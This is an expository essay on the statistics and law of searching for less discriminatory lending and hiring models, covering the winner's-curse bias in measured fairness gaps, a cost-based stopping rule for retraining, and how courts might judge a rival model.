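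Adult has a higher *h* partly because it has more people. Suppose a fifth of each data set serves as the test set, and two candidate models give different predictions for 5% of the people in each group. The standard error of the difference between their gaps is then about 3.4 points on German Credit and 0.6 points on Adult. Differences of one or two points between models are visible on Adult but too small to distinguish from noise on German Credit.

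The value of *h* also depends on how much the candidates' true gaps differ. In the earlier formula, the real improvement from 100 candidates equals 2.51 × *s* × √*h*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the true gaps. The 4.53-point cut for decision trees on Adult therefore implies an *s* of about 1.8 points, while the 0.58-point cut for forests with new seeds implies only about 0.26. A single decision tree can change a lot when its training records change, but a forest combines many trees, so their changes partly cancel. This fits the last column, where decision trees have the highest rate on Adult and forests with new seeds have the lowest.

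The small number of inputs may also have helped. With only four features, many people in Adult have identical inputs, so a slight change in the model can reverse the decision for a large group at once. That would move the gap in the validation and test sets together.

A search can be useful even if its rate in the last column is low. With new seeds, the forest search missed the least disparate model in 70% of draws but still reduced the gap on average. When Laufer and colleagues increased the number of resampled forests from 2 to 100, the chosen model's average disparity on the test set fell, but so did its chance of being the best. A larger pool contains better models, but also more models that might do slightly better than the chosen one on new people.

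The last column also understates how often the search finds the model with the smallest true gap. Chance error affects the gaps measured on the test set too, so the fairest of the hundred models may not have the lowest gap there.

### Why the lowest measurement is still the best guess

The lowest measured gap underestimates that model's true gap on average, but this is no reason to choose a different model. In the lender example, where *h* was 0.2, the winner had a measured gap of 4.4 points and an expected true gap of 8.9. A rival with a measured gap of 6 points would have an expected true gap of 9.2. Every candidate's lead over the average shrinks by the same proportion, so the candidate with the lowest measured gap also has the lowest expected true gap.

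This works because the average and *h* are the same for every candidate. Laufer and colleagues retrained one type of model in one way, so all the candidates in a search came from a single model distribution. The firm has no reason to prefer any candidate before measuring them, so even a noisy measurement helps it choose. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) states the condition formally: given one fixed data set, the retrained models are independent draws from the same distribution.

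If the candidates included both logistic regressions and neural networks, the two kinds could have different averages and different values of *h*, so the candidate with the lowest measured gap might not be the best choice. Laufer and colleagues leave such comparisons to case-by-case judgement.

### What the asterisks leave out

Each of the 2,000 repetitions drew a new sample from the same 10,000 models, but the training, validation and test sets stayed the same. An asterisk therefore means that nearly any search through this pool of models would have reduced disparity on this test set. The stated significance doesn't account for the different result that another random sample of people might have given.

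This matters most for the smallest reductions. Suppose again that the Adult test set holds a fifth of the records. If a chosen forest and a typical one disagreed about 5% of the people in each group, the standard error of the difference between their gaps would be 0.6 points, as large as the reduction from new seeds. If they disagreed about only 1%, the standard error would be 0.26 points, and the reduction would be a little over two standard errors. Averaging over 2,000 draws removes some of this error, but much of it could remain because the chosen forests probably resemble one another and all of them are tested on the same people. This error is less of a concern for the decision trees. Even if a chosen tree and a typical one disagreed about 10% of people, the reduction of 4.53 points would be more than five standard errors.

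In another way, the standard for an asterisk is demanding, because nearly every individual search has to succeed. On German Credit, logistic regression reduced the gap by 1.36 points on average, more than either forest search achieved on Adult. That result has no asterisk because the gap widened in too many of the draws.

Laufer and colleagues could have estimated the missing error by repeating the experiment on new random splits. Hays and colleagues later treated a complete data set as the whole population instead and sampled 3,000 records from it, so they knew the true disparity of every model.

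### Should a firm answer for the models it rejected?

When a firm trains 100 models and uses one, at least one of the 99 it rejects may have a smaller gap on the test set than the model it chose. In the Adult experiment, this happened in 27% of the decision-tree searches and 70% of the forest searches with new seeds. On German Credit, it happened in over 98% of searches of every kind. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a firm can search in good faith and still reject models that later prove less disparate, so it may be unwise to punish firms for rejecting them. An earlier version of their paper, *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), reported the same results without this conclusion.

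They were responding to *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* (Scherer, King and Mrkonich, 2019), which proposed new legal standards for hiring algorithms. Scherer and colleagues note that no employer can test every possible model. Training often stops at a model that small adjustments cannot improve, even though a quite different model might be better, and two neural networks trained on the same data can turn out differently. A plaintiff with enough time may therefore always find a model that is as accurate as the employer's and produces less disparity. Scherer and colleagues think it would be punitive to hold an employer liable for past decisions because of a model it did not know about.

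Under their proposal, the plaintiff would have to show that the employer considered an alternative modelling method and rejected it. The alternative would also have to serve the employer's legitimate interests, reasonably improve the selection rate of the plaintiff's group, and not unreasonably weaken the employer's ability to pick the best candidates. If the employer had never considered the alternative, a court could order it to change its model but could not penalise it for having used the old one.

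Scherer and colleagues meant this rule to protect employers, but it could discourage them from searching for models with less disparity. A plaintiff has no rejected alternatives to point to if an employer trained only one model, but an employer that trained 100 has rejected 99 and has probably kept records of how they performed.

How serious this problem is depends on which figures a court would use. If it used the validation results the employer had when it chose, an employer that kept the least disparate model would be safe, because every rejected model had looked at least as disparate. If it used results from later applicants, a rejected model could easily look less disparate. Scherer and colleagues do not specify which figures count, but they say the plaintiff must show that the rejection was objectively unreasonable, which favours the figures available at the time. They also refer to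 alternative methods, so a court might not treat the same forest with another seed as an alternative.

Selection would also bias later figures. A plaintiff who measured all 99 rejected models on new applicants and presented the one with the smallest disparity would be picking the lowest of 99 noisy measurements. On a data set the size of German Credit, most of that model's apparent advantage could be due to chance.

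Laufer and colleagues' argument is a defense only for an employer that followed its measurements and was unlucky. Measurement error would not explain an employer's choice to pass over a model that the validation results showed to be clearly less disparate and just as useful.

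## A rule for when to stop retraining

A firm that retrains to find a less disparate model has to stop at some point, even though the next model might be better. In 2022 a financial services blog complained that nobody had proposed a limit on such searches. Hays and colleagues have since proposed one. Under their rule, the firm keeps the least disparate model it has found and stops once it can show, with high probability, that training another would not be worth the cost.

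### What one more model is worth

The firm starts with two amounts: *c*, the cost of training one model, and *b*, the value it places on reducing disparity by one unit. Disparity here runs from 0 to 1, so one unit is 100 percentage points. The threshold for stopping is

*γ* = *c* / *b*

Suppose a model costs $500 to train and the firm values a one-percentage-point reduction in disparity at $5,000. Then *b* is $500,000 and *γ* is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. The firm should train another model only if it expects that model to reduce disparity by more than 0.1 points.

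Hays and colleagues do not say how much a firm should value a reduction, and a court might well disagree with the firm's figure. But the firm can choose this figure during the search, because the guarantee holds whenever the firm stops searching.

For the *t*-th model, let *Q*ₜ be the true disparity and *Q̂*ₜ the measured one. After *t* models, the running winner is the model with the lowest measured disparity so far. Let *U*ₜ be the winner's true disparity and *Û*ₜ its measured disparity. A new winner always measures lower than the old one, but its true disparity may be higher. The firm may stop when

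E[*U*ₜ − *U*ₜ₊₁ | *Û*ₜ] ≤ *γ*

The left side is the average reduction in the winner's true disparity from one more model, given what the current winner measures.

Every candidate must also meet the firm's business needs. The firm can discard any model below a chosen accuracy and train another in its place, but *c* should then include the cost of the discarded models.

### The chance of beating the winner

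Assume for now that the firm can measure disparity exactly, and that its winner has a disparity of *u*. A new model helps only if it has less disparity than *u*, so

expected gain = *p*(*u*) × *μ*(*u*)

where *p*(*u*) is the chance that the new model beats the winner and *μ*(*u*) is the average improvement if it does. If the chance is 2% and the average improvement is 1.5 points, the expected gain is 0.03 points.

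The firm knows neither quantity, because it has seen only a sample from the model distribution, but it can put an upper limit on each. Disparity cannot fall below zero, so the improvement cannot exceed *u*.

We can bound the chance that the next model beats the best one so far by giving each model a rank equal to the share of the model distribution that has less disparity. If the models are independent draws, their ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best model's rank equals this chance. After 100 models the chance averages 1 in 101, or about 1%, but it could be much higher for a firm that has drawn 100 poor models. In 95 out of 100 searches of exactly 100 models, the chance is below 3.0%.

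A firm that checks after every model and stops when the result suits it needs a stronger guarantee, because each check is another opportunity for bad luck to mislead it. Hays and colleagues derive a limit that holds at every possible stopping time at once. Their proof amounts to a betting argument. Imagine a gambler who bets before each draw that the new model's rank will be at least *θ*. If it is, the gambler's money grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *θ*), and otherwise the gambler loses it all, which makes the bet fair. The gambler starts with $1 spread evenly over every *θ* from 0 to 1. After *t* models, only the bets with *θ* below the winner's rank *V* survive, and together they are worth

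[1/(1 − *V*)^(*t* − 1) − 1] / (*t* − 1)

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into 1/*δ* dollars is at most *δ*, a result that mathematicians call Ville's inequality. Setting the gambler's money equal to 1/*δ* and solving for *V* gives the limit on the chance of beating the winner:

*p̄*ₜ = 1 − [1 + (*t* − 1)/*δ*]^(−1/(*t* − 1)), for *t* ≥ 2

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the winner's rank stays within this limit no matter how long the search runs. The firm multiplies the limit by the winner's disparity and stops retraining when the product falls below *γ*.

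Suppose the firm accepts a failure probability *δ* of 0.05 and its winner has a gap of 0.10, or 10 points.

| Models trained | Upper limit on the chance of beating the winner | Upper limit on the expected gain from one more model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0439 |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.0074 |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.12% | 0.0001 |

With the threshold *γ* = 0.001 from the earlier example, the firm could stop after 985 models, or sooner if the winner's gap fell below 10 points. It can also calculate the longest possible search in advance. No improvement can exceed 1, so the search must end once the chance of an improvement falls below *γ*, which happens after about 12,400 models.

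These limits apply to the gain from a single model. If one more model is not worth its cost, a larger batch isn't either, because each additional model reduces disparity by less on average and costs the same. A large batch could still reduce disparity considerably. Under the same two limits, another 100 models after the first 1,000 could remove as much as 6.3 of the 10 points on average. The firm could stop only because those models would cost $50,000 and it values 6.3 points at $31,500.

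### Assumptions about the best models

The basic rule allows for the possibility that any model that beats the winner has no disparity at all, but small improvements are usually more common than large ones. In the earlier example of a lender with 100 candidates, a model that beat the winner's measured gap of 4.4 points would improve on it by only about 0.8 points on average.

A firm can use a smaller upper limit on the improvement if it can justify an assumption about the left tail of the model distribution, meaning the models with the least disparity. The table shows how each assumption would change that limit after 100 models if the winning model had a gap of 10 points.

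| Assumption | Limit on the average improvement | Limit on the expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0.74 points |
| Models become no more common as disparity falls towards zero | 5 points | 0.37 points |
| The average improvement shrinks as the winner gets better, and it is 1 point for a winner at 12 points | 1 point | 0.07 points |
| No model has a gap below 8 points | 2 points | 0.15 points |

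The numbers in the last two rows are only examples. A firm would have to defend its own numbers, and an opponent could argue that the firm picked them to end the search early.

Hays and colleagues therefore offer a second algorithm, which uses the trained models to estimate the average improvement. For a failure probability of 0.05, the firm first trains 74 models and finds the level of measured disparity that about a third of them fall below. It then trains more models and estimates the average gap between this level and the disparities that fall below it. If the average improvement shrinks at lower levels of disparity, this estimate is also an upper limit on the improvement over the winner.

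In the experiments, the second algorithm did slightly worse than the basic rule because it has to allow for errors in its estimate, and that allowance is large in a short search. After 100 further models, about 33 would lie below the chosen level, and the lowest limit the formula could then give for the average improvement would be 29 points, even if all the models were nearly identical. The basic rule would give a limit of 10 points for a winner with a gap of 10. The second algorithm would need roughly 290 further models before it could do better than that.

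### From true to measured disparity

A real firm sees only measured disparities. It can apply the same formula to them, but the result limits how much the winner's measured disparity is likely to fall, whereas the firm wants to know about its true disparity. To connect the two, Hays and colleagues assume a non-decreasing selection effect. In words, when another model joins the search, the average difference between the winner's true and measured disparity stays the same or grows. In symbols:

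E[*U*ₜ₊₁ − *Û*ₜ₊₁ | *Û*ₜ] ≥ E[*U*ₜ − *Û*ₜ | *Û*ₜ]

Rearranging this shows that the expected fall in true disparity is no larger than the expected fall in measured disparity. Any upper limit on the expected measured fall therefore also applies to the expected true fall.

The inequality is printed in the opposite direction in the paper. As printed, it would describe a shrinking selection effect, and the theorem would not follow. The version given here matches the paper's verbal description and is the one the proof requires.

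The assumption is plausible because luck usually contributes more to extreme measurements than to moderate ones. In the lender example, where *h* was 0.2, if the winner's measured gap is 1 point lower, its true gap is only 0.2 points lower on average, so the selection effect is 0.8 points larger. If the tails thin out more slowly than a normal distribution's, the effect may stop growing, but the assumption holds as long as the effect doesn't shrink.

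The proof of this rule can fail if a training procedure occasionally produces a very different model. Suppose 99% of a procedure's models have a true gap of 10 points, 1% have a true gap of 2, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If a firm has trained 100 models, all of the common kind, the best one might have a measured gap of 7.5 points but a true gap of 10. If the next model were of the rare kind, it would reduce the measured gap by about 5.5 points and the true gap by 8. On average, training one more model would reduce the measured gap by 0.06 points and the true gap by 0.08. The rule's limit of 0.55 points is loose enough to hold here, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

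### The winner's reported disparity is still too low

A firm that meets the stopping condition has evidence about the value of further search, but it still needs a test set to measure how disparate its chosen model is. The lender whose winning model had a measured gap of 4.4 points and a true gap of 8.9 could correctly certify that one more model would gain at most about 0.32 points, and still report only about half the true gap.

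Noisier data can make the certificate easier to obtain. If the lender had four times as many held-out people, its winner would measure about 6.5 points instead of 4.4, and the limit on the gain after 100 models would rise from 0.32 to 0.48. The lender with less data could therefore stop sooner. This fits the theory, because a search guided by noisy measurements finds fewer real improvements. But the rule only compares stopping with training another model, and collecting more held-out data might be better than either.

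### Retraining on census and mortgage data

To test the rule, Hays and colleagues treated three complete data sets as populations with known disparities and drew 45 samples of 3,000 people from each. With Adult, the models again predicted income. With Folktables, a newer collection of census data, they predicted who was employed in Alabama in 2018. With mortgage records that US lenders must disclose under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), they predicted which applications in New York led to a loan in 2017. Disparity was the gap in selection rates between people recorded as white and everyone else.

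The experiments used logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which add small decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Each type had pools of 5,000 trained models, and drawing models at random from a pool simulated a search.

Disparity varied by about 20 points among retrained models, while accuracy varied by less than 5. On the mortgage data, however, choosing the least disparate model could reduce accuracy by about 5%. In every combination of data set and model type, the expected gain from training one more model had fallen to hundredths of a percent by about the 60th model, and in several it was extremely small before the tenth.

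The rule usually trained tens more models than a firm with full information would have. The overshoot was larger for logistic regression on all three data sets, and for every model type on the mortgage data. It also depends heavily on the threshold. If the winner measures 10 points, the basic rule needs about 2,100 models to certify an expected gain below 0.05 points, although the true gains could fall that low after about 60.

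Hays and colleagues repeated the experiment with Fairlearn, the toolkit from the d-hacking study, set to allow a gap of at most 20 points. Fairlearn lowered the disparities overall, but they still varied substantially between retrained models. The stopping rule's limits were about as loose as before.

### How often the guarantee failed

With a failure probability of 0.05, the true expected gain should exceed the rule's limit at some point in at most 5% of searches. When the simulated firm could see true disparities, this happened fewer than ten times in all, although there were 225,000 searches for each combination of data set and model type. When the firm saw only measured disparities, it happened far more often:

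| Model type | Adult | Folktables | HMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.6% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Random forest | 7.7% | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.6% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| Logistic regression with Fairlearn | 21.9% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Random forest with Fairlearn | 27.3% | 48.4% | 4.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees with Fairlearn | 14.6% | 47.5% | 0.0% |

Ten of the 18 combinations missed the 5% target. The true failure rates could be higher, because each simulated search ended after 100 models.

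Hays and colleagues attribute these failures to violations of the non-decreasing selection effect assumption, and they believe their simulation caused these violations. The theorem concerns the average true disparity of all the models that could have produced a given measurement, but in a pool of 5,000 models, usually only one has that measurement. If the selected model's true disparity is much worse than its measured disparity, there are no other models with the same measurement to average it against, and the assumption fails.

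This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The paper's argument that the assumption would hold in real use relies on plots of how the selection effect changes, and the formula for those plots has the same reversed sign as the printed assumption. The low failure rates on the mortgage data may also come from looser limits, since the rule overshot badly there. Until someone tests the rule on a much larger or continuous pool of models, a firm should not assume that a 95% guarantee based on measured disparities holds 95% of the time.

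### Searches that learn from earlier results

The rule requires each model to be an independent draw from one fixed training procedure. The procedure can be broad enough to choose at random between random forests and neural networks, or to pick random hyperparameters (settings the developer fixes before training, such as the depth of a decision tree). But the results of earlier models must not influence how the firm trains later ones.

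Many practical searches break this condition because learning from earlier results helps. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of searching for models that detect fraudulent bank account applications. Fair Random Search draws hyperparameters independently, so the stopping rule could cover it. FairTPE concentrates on settings similar to those that have done well so far, and Fairband trains many candidates briefly, then gives more training only to the promising ones. Neither produces independent draws.

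Cruz and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the lowest false positive rate of any age group by the highest, so 100% means that honest applicants in every group were equally likely to be refused. With the same training budget, FairTPE reached 80.0% on the test set and Fair Random Search reached 68.6%. FairTPE's models caught less fraud, 59.2% compared with 62.6%, but a firm that cares mostly about fairness could prefer it.

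Learning from held-out results can also make the selection effect much larger. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using random data on which no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. They had 10,000 training records, 10,000 held-out records and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the outcome. They kept attributes that happened to correlate with the outcome in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into one model, which scored over 63% on the held-out data. The best of 10,000 independent models that guessed at random would have scored only about 52%.

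The combined model did so well because it added up hundreds of small coincidences in the held-out data. A lender could reduce its measured disparity the same way, by keeping every adjustment that narrowed the gap on its validation set and building the next model on those adjustments. Counting only the finished models would then greatly understate how much the lender had used the data.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable held-out set that the developer can consult only through an algorithm. If a model's results on the training and held-out data are close, the algorithm reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and it stops answering after too many such cases. In the same experiment, this method kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy. It would help a lender measure disparity during an adaptive search, but not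 decide when to stop.

Independent random search seems much safer, at least for accuracy. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compares tuning on a separate validation set, the usual precaution, with tuning directly on the test set in an experiment with 36,000 models. Tuning on the test set produced overly favourable results in all 40 combinations of model design and benchmark, but the effect was much smaller than worst-case theory predicts. On one image benchmark, the two approaches chose the same settings in 48.3% of runs. Disparity is usually noisier than accuracy, so random search may be less safe for finding the fairest model.

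Stopping rules exist for adaptive searches. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) develops one for a method that uses the results so far to build a probabilistic model of how untried settings would perform. The search stops when no untried setting has an expected improvement worth the cost of trying it. This is the same comparison of cost and benefit, but the expected improvement comes from the probabilistic model and the guarantee concerns average performance under that model, so a firm using the rule in court would have to defend the model. Hays and colleagues leave extending their own guarantee to adaptive searches as an open problem.

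### Larger data sets and other procedures

Lenders often train credit models on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, with up to thousands of features. Hays and colleagues expect retrained models to differ less at that scale and to cost more to train, so the search should stop sooner. Measurement error should also be smaller with that much data. Cruz and colleagues used fraud data on more than 500,000 applications, and the models chosen by Fair Random Search scored 64.1% for fairness on the validation set and 68.6% on the test set. Fairness also rose by about 3 points from validation to test in searches that ignored it, so the two sets probably differed, but there is no sign the validation figure was too favourable.

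The rule also cannot show that a different procedure would do no better. A firm might prove that retraining its random forest is no longer worthwhile even though a different set of input features would have halved the gap. Hays and colleagues suggest that a firm could use the certificate as a reason to work on other parts of its development process.

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, address this broader question from the plaintiff's side. They derive a formula for the trade-off between a model's prediction error and its gap in selection rates. A plaintiff can fit the formula by training as few as seven small models, then use it to estimate how small a gap would be possible in a model as large as the defendant's, without training one that large. The defendant would have to supply a small sample of its training data and estimates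 of its model's size and how much data the model was trained on. So far, Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on synthetic data.

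## A rival model offered in court when no unseen data remains

In the searches so far, a firm chose among its own models and measured them on people it had kept out of training. A court may face a harder comparison, between the firm's model and one that a plaintiff built after seeing all of the firm's records. Laufer and colleagues describe such a case in a thought experiment. A lender has too little data to train a complex model reliably, so it uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of an applicant's features into a probability of repayment. Rejected applicants sue. Their expert obtains the development data, which the lender used to build its model, and the records of everyone who has applied since. The expert then builds a neural network that beats the lender's model on every available measure of accuracy and disparity, in both sets of records.

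Laufer and colleagues argue that these figures cannot establish that the network is a less discriminatory alternative. The expert could have used every available record to build it, so no held-out data remain. The later applicants' records are a fair test only of the lender's model, which the lender fixed before they applied. Comparing the two on those records would therefore favour the network even if the models were equally good. If the plaintiffs sued because the lender's measured gap was unusually large, that figure is probably too high, which favours the network further.

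### A useless rule with perfect figures

A court might try to measure accuracy and the gap in selection rates on different data. Accuracy depends on who repaid, which can take years to find out for recent applicants, so the court would measure it on the development data. The court could measure the gap on the later applicants, who are the people the lawsuit is about, because selection rates can be calculated without knowing who repaid.

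Laufer and colleagues prove that a worthless rule can pass this test. Their Proposition 1 states that if no two applicants are identical, some decision rule has perfect accuracy on one data set and zero disparity on another. To prove it, they construct a rule that approves everyone in the development data who repaid and refuses everyone who did not, so it makes no errors there. The rule approves all the later applicants, so both groups have a selection rate of 100% and the gap is zero. Because no two applicants are identical, an applicant's features determine which decision applies.

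If the lender objects that approving everyone would ruin it, the rule could instead approve an arbitrary 30% of the later applicants in each group, and the gap would still be zero. The expert could also add any instruction for people in neither data set, including one to refuse every woman, without changing the measured figures. Those figures therefore contain no information about how the rule would treat new applicants.

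A court would not accept a list of past applicants as a lending model, but banning such lists would not solve the problem, because ordinary models can also memorise. A nearest-neighbour model predicts that an applicant will behave like the most similar person in its training records. When it scores someone in those records, the closest match is that same person, so the prediction is always right. A large enough neural network can also fit its training records perfectly. The expert could also train the network to equalise approval rates among the later applicants, because this requires no repayment data. Laufer and colleagues see no clear line between such a list and these models, and conclude that measured figures alone cannot define a less discriminatory alternative.

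### Projected performance

They propose defining a less discriminatory alternative by projected performance, meaning the accuracy and disparity that a model is expected to show on future people. A rival model qualifies if one can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates.

Developers normally project a model's performance by measuring it on held-out data. Without such data, a court has to use the way each model was built to judge how far to trust its figures, which is why the definition depends on reasonableness. Complexity is the main consideration, because a flexible model is more likely to have fitted chance patterns. A lead on the training records therefore means less for a neural network than for another logistic regression.

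Complexity is an imperfect guide to how well a model will generalise, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge recent research in which very large models generalised well. They offer no numerical test of reasonableness, so their standard leaves much for the judge to decide. It could also favour a lender that uses a crude model, because most better models would be more complex.

The requirement of a significantly smaller gap has a computational justification. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least disparate model at a given level of utility is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, even for a firm that knows everything about its population. But such a firm could efficiently find a model whose gap is close to the minimum. If a plaintiff had to show more than a tiny improvement, the firm could protect itself without finding the exact minimum. A real firm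 has only a sample of its population, so it could not rely on this result directly.

### Comparing models from different methods

When two models belong to the same class, Laufer and colleagues think a court can usually project their performance from their measured performance on representative data. The lender example shows why. If true gaps and measurement errors follow normal distributions,

projected gap = mean gap + *h* × (measured gap − mean gap)

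where the mean gap is the average for the training method and *h* is, as before, the real share of the variation. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, start from the same formula to correct the results of online experiments at Meta, which look too good when the company selects the most successful ones. Within one model distribution, the correction never changes the candidates' order.

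Suppose a court compares two models trained by different methods, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true gap | 8 points | 9 points |
| Standard deviation of true gaps | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| Real share of variation, *h* | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Candidate's measured gap | 5.0 points | 5.5 points |
| Candidate's projected gap | 7.8 points | 7.25 points |

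For method A, *h* is 0.25/(0.25 + 4), or about 0.06, and the projected gap is 8 − 0.06 × 3 ≈ 7.8. For method B, *h* is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, and the projected gap is 9 − 0.5 × 3.5 = 7.25. The candidate from A has the lower measured gap but the higher projected one. Models from A hardly differ from one another, so a result 3 points below their mean is almost entirely luck. To match B's projection, A's candidate would need a measured gap of almost 5 points favouring the other group.

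The example does not prove that B's candidate is fairer. Its true gap could easily be 1.4 points above or below the projection, and there is only about a 65% chance that it is smaller than the gap for A's candidate. A court would probably not call B's gap significantly smaller on that evidence.

The reversal also depends on the errors being independent. If the court scores both models on the same applicants, the models share part of the error. The low result for A's candidate then suggests that this sample makes every model look fairer than it is, including B's. The original order returns once more than about 55% of the error variance is shared. At 75%, for example, the projected gaps would be about 7.9 points for A and 8.1 for B.

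The projections also depend on the assumed distribution. Mudd and colleagues correct extreme results less than the simple formula does, in case large effects are more common than a normal distribution implies. With the same means, spreads and independent errors, their method would project 6.9 points for A and 7.2 for B. So experts for the two sides could rank the models differently even if each used a defensible formula.

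Their adjustment makes sense for online experiments, where an extreme result may reflect a real effect. In a lawsuit, an extreme result may also mean that the expert trained the network on the applicants used to score it. All these calculations assume that measurement errors average zero, which is true for held-out people but not for people the model has memorised. The rule in Proposition 1 always has a measured gap of zero, whatever its true gap, so no correction of this kind can recover the true gap.

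### Where the means and spreads could come from

Laufer and colleagues left open how to compare models from different distributions without held-out data. The later guarantee by Hays and colleagues covers repeated runs of one training procedure, so it cannot rank two parties' models. But it suggests that a neutral expert could supply the missing numbers by running each side's procedure many times on the development data and measuring the resulting models on later applicants, who would be held out for these new models. For each method, the average measured gap would estimate the mean, and the variance of the measured gaps, minus the error variance, would estimate the variance of the true gaps.

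For method B, the measured gaps would have a variance of about 8. Subtracting an error variance of 4 would leave a true variance of about 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. Method A's true spread would be harder to estimate, because error would account for 4 of the 4.25 variance in its measured gaps. Even with 100 models and independent errors, the estimated variance would have a standard error of 0.6, so the expert could not tell A's true variance of 0.25 from zero. If all the models were scored on the same people, their shared error would also shift the estimated means.

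Rerunning the procedures would not remove every advantage the plaintiff gained from the later data. The plaintiff's expert might have chosen the network's features or settings because they reduced the gap among the later applicants, and the new models would keep those choices even if their training data included none of those applicants.

Mudd and colleagues estimate the spread of true effects from a curated set of past experiments. A lender that has developed credit models for years might have a comparable history, but a plaintiff who offers one neural network has none. The two sides could also disagree about which history is relevant, because each would prefer the one that helped its case. For example, the mean gap might be 9 points for neural networks in general but 5 for networks trained with a strong fairness penalty.

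The court would also need to know how the expert arrived at the network, because examining the finished network would not reveal whether the expert had discarded other results. Mudd and colleagues show that their formula needs no further correction when a company tests many different changes and launches those that meet a fixed standard, but does need one when someone tests a single change repeatedly and uses only the favourable results. The formula would therefore be misleading if the expert scored one network on several samples and reported the lowest gap, which is a form of d-hacking.

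*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) found that courts often fail to obtain this kind of information. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings it reviewed in which defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. In one California case, the court relied partly on published validation studies. A New Jersey court later granted access, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies before it. The defence in that case could point to a similar program whose source code had revealed a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt and that nobody could have found from the program's documentation.

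These were criminal cases about a vendor's software, but both sides of a lending case also have reasons to withhold information. The lender can claim trade secrecy over its model and data, and the plaintiff's expert has a reason to present only the best network. Cen, Ismael and Zheng suggest that courts can often substitute one kind of access for another, such as allowing supervised testing instead of disclosing source code. A court could likewise have each side's training procedure rerun under supervision, if it could pay for the computing and expertise.

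### What the lender could have known

Even if a court could project each model's performance perfectly from the data, it would have to decide which data to use. Laufer and colleagues give an example with two models, *h*₁ and *h*₂, that appear to have the same accuracy and disparity on the development data. The lender has no reason to prefer either and picks *h*₁. Data from later applicants provide evidence that *h*₂ has the smaller disparity, and a plaintiff presents *h*₂ as a less discriminatory alternative.

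Two such models will nearly always show different gaps on later data, even if their true gaps are identical. If each gap is measured independently with a standard error of 1 point, the measured gaps will differ by 1.1 points on average. A plaintiff who could search 100 such models afterwards would almost certainly find one that appeared better than the lender's choice.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court judging the lender's past conduct should use only the development data, because that was all the lender had when it chose its model. This standard would also encourage lenders to search for fairer models, since they could check compliance before using one. A court trying to reduce future discrimination should use all the data. The advantage of *h*₂ may be partly luck, but without other information, *h*₂ is more likely than *h*₁ to have the smaller gap among new applicants.

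They don't resolve this conflict. A court could try ordering the lender to switch to *h*₂ without penalising it for having used *h*₁. Scherer and colleagues proposed a similar approach for alternatives that an employer had never considered. But under the employment statute, a plaintiff who cannot show a less discriminatory alternative loses the case. If only development data count towards that showing, *h*₂ does not qualify, and the court has no violation on which to base an order. If later data also count, the lender becomes liable for a difference it could not have detected.

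Even if the comparison were limited to development data, a plaintiff could use later records to argue that the development data never represented the lender's real applicants. The plaintiff could also challenge the features the lender recorded or the outcome it chose to predict. Laufer and colleagues leave both kinds of challenge outside their definition.

### Freezing both models and waiting

The claim that no held-out data remain applies only to records that already exist. A court could order both sides to submit a final model, wait for new applications and score every new applicant with both. Neither side could have fitted its model to these people. (Withholding a random part of the later records from the plaintiff at the start would achieve much the same thing without the wait.)

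This would give a sound comparison of selection rates. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the two models disagree about 10% of each group. The standard error of the difference between the models' selection-rate gaps is then √(0.1/1,000 + 0.1/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so an improvement of 3 points would be just over two standard errors. The plaintiff could submit only one model, because choosing among several would turn the new applicants into a validation set.

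Accuracy is harder to compare because the lender learns who repays only among the people it approves, which is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose each model approves 300 of 1,000 new applicants, and 200 applicants are approved by both. The lender lends to the 300 its own model approved, and 270 of them repay, including 184 of the 200 approved by both. The network also approved 100 people who never received a loan. Depending on how many of them would have repaid, its repayment rate could be anywhere from 61% to 95%, compared with 90% for the lender's model. These data are therefore not enough to determine whether the network meets the lender's business needs.

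Scoring both models only on people who received loans does not solve this. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) point out in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that testing a model on a different population from the one it will serve can be highly misleading, especially for fairness measures. They instead estimate rejected applicants' missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar features, and they used this approach on credit data to find a model with less disparity than an existing benchmark.

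Their approach assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features would repay at the same rate. This fails if loan officers base some decisions on information outside the records, such as an impression from an interview. If the lender's model makes every decision from the recorded features, that problem disappears, but the lender has then refused everyone with certain combinations of features. With no approved applicants who share those combinations, any estimate of how the refused applicants would repay must be extrapolated from people with different features.

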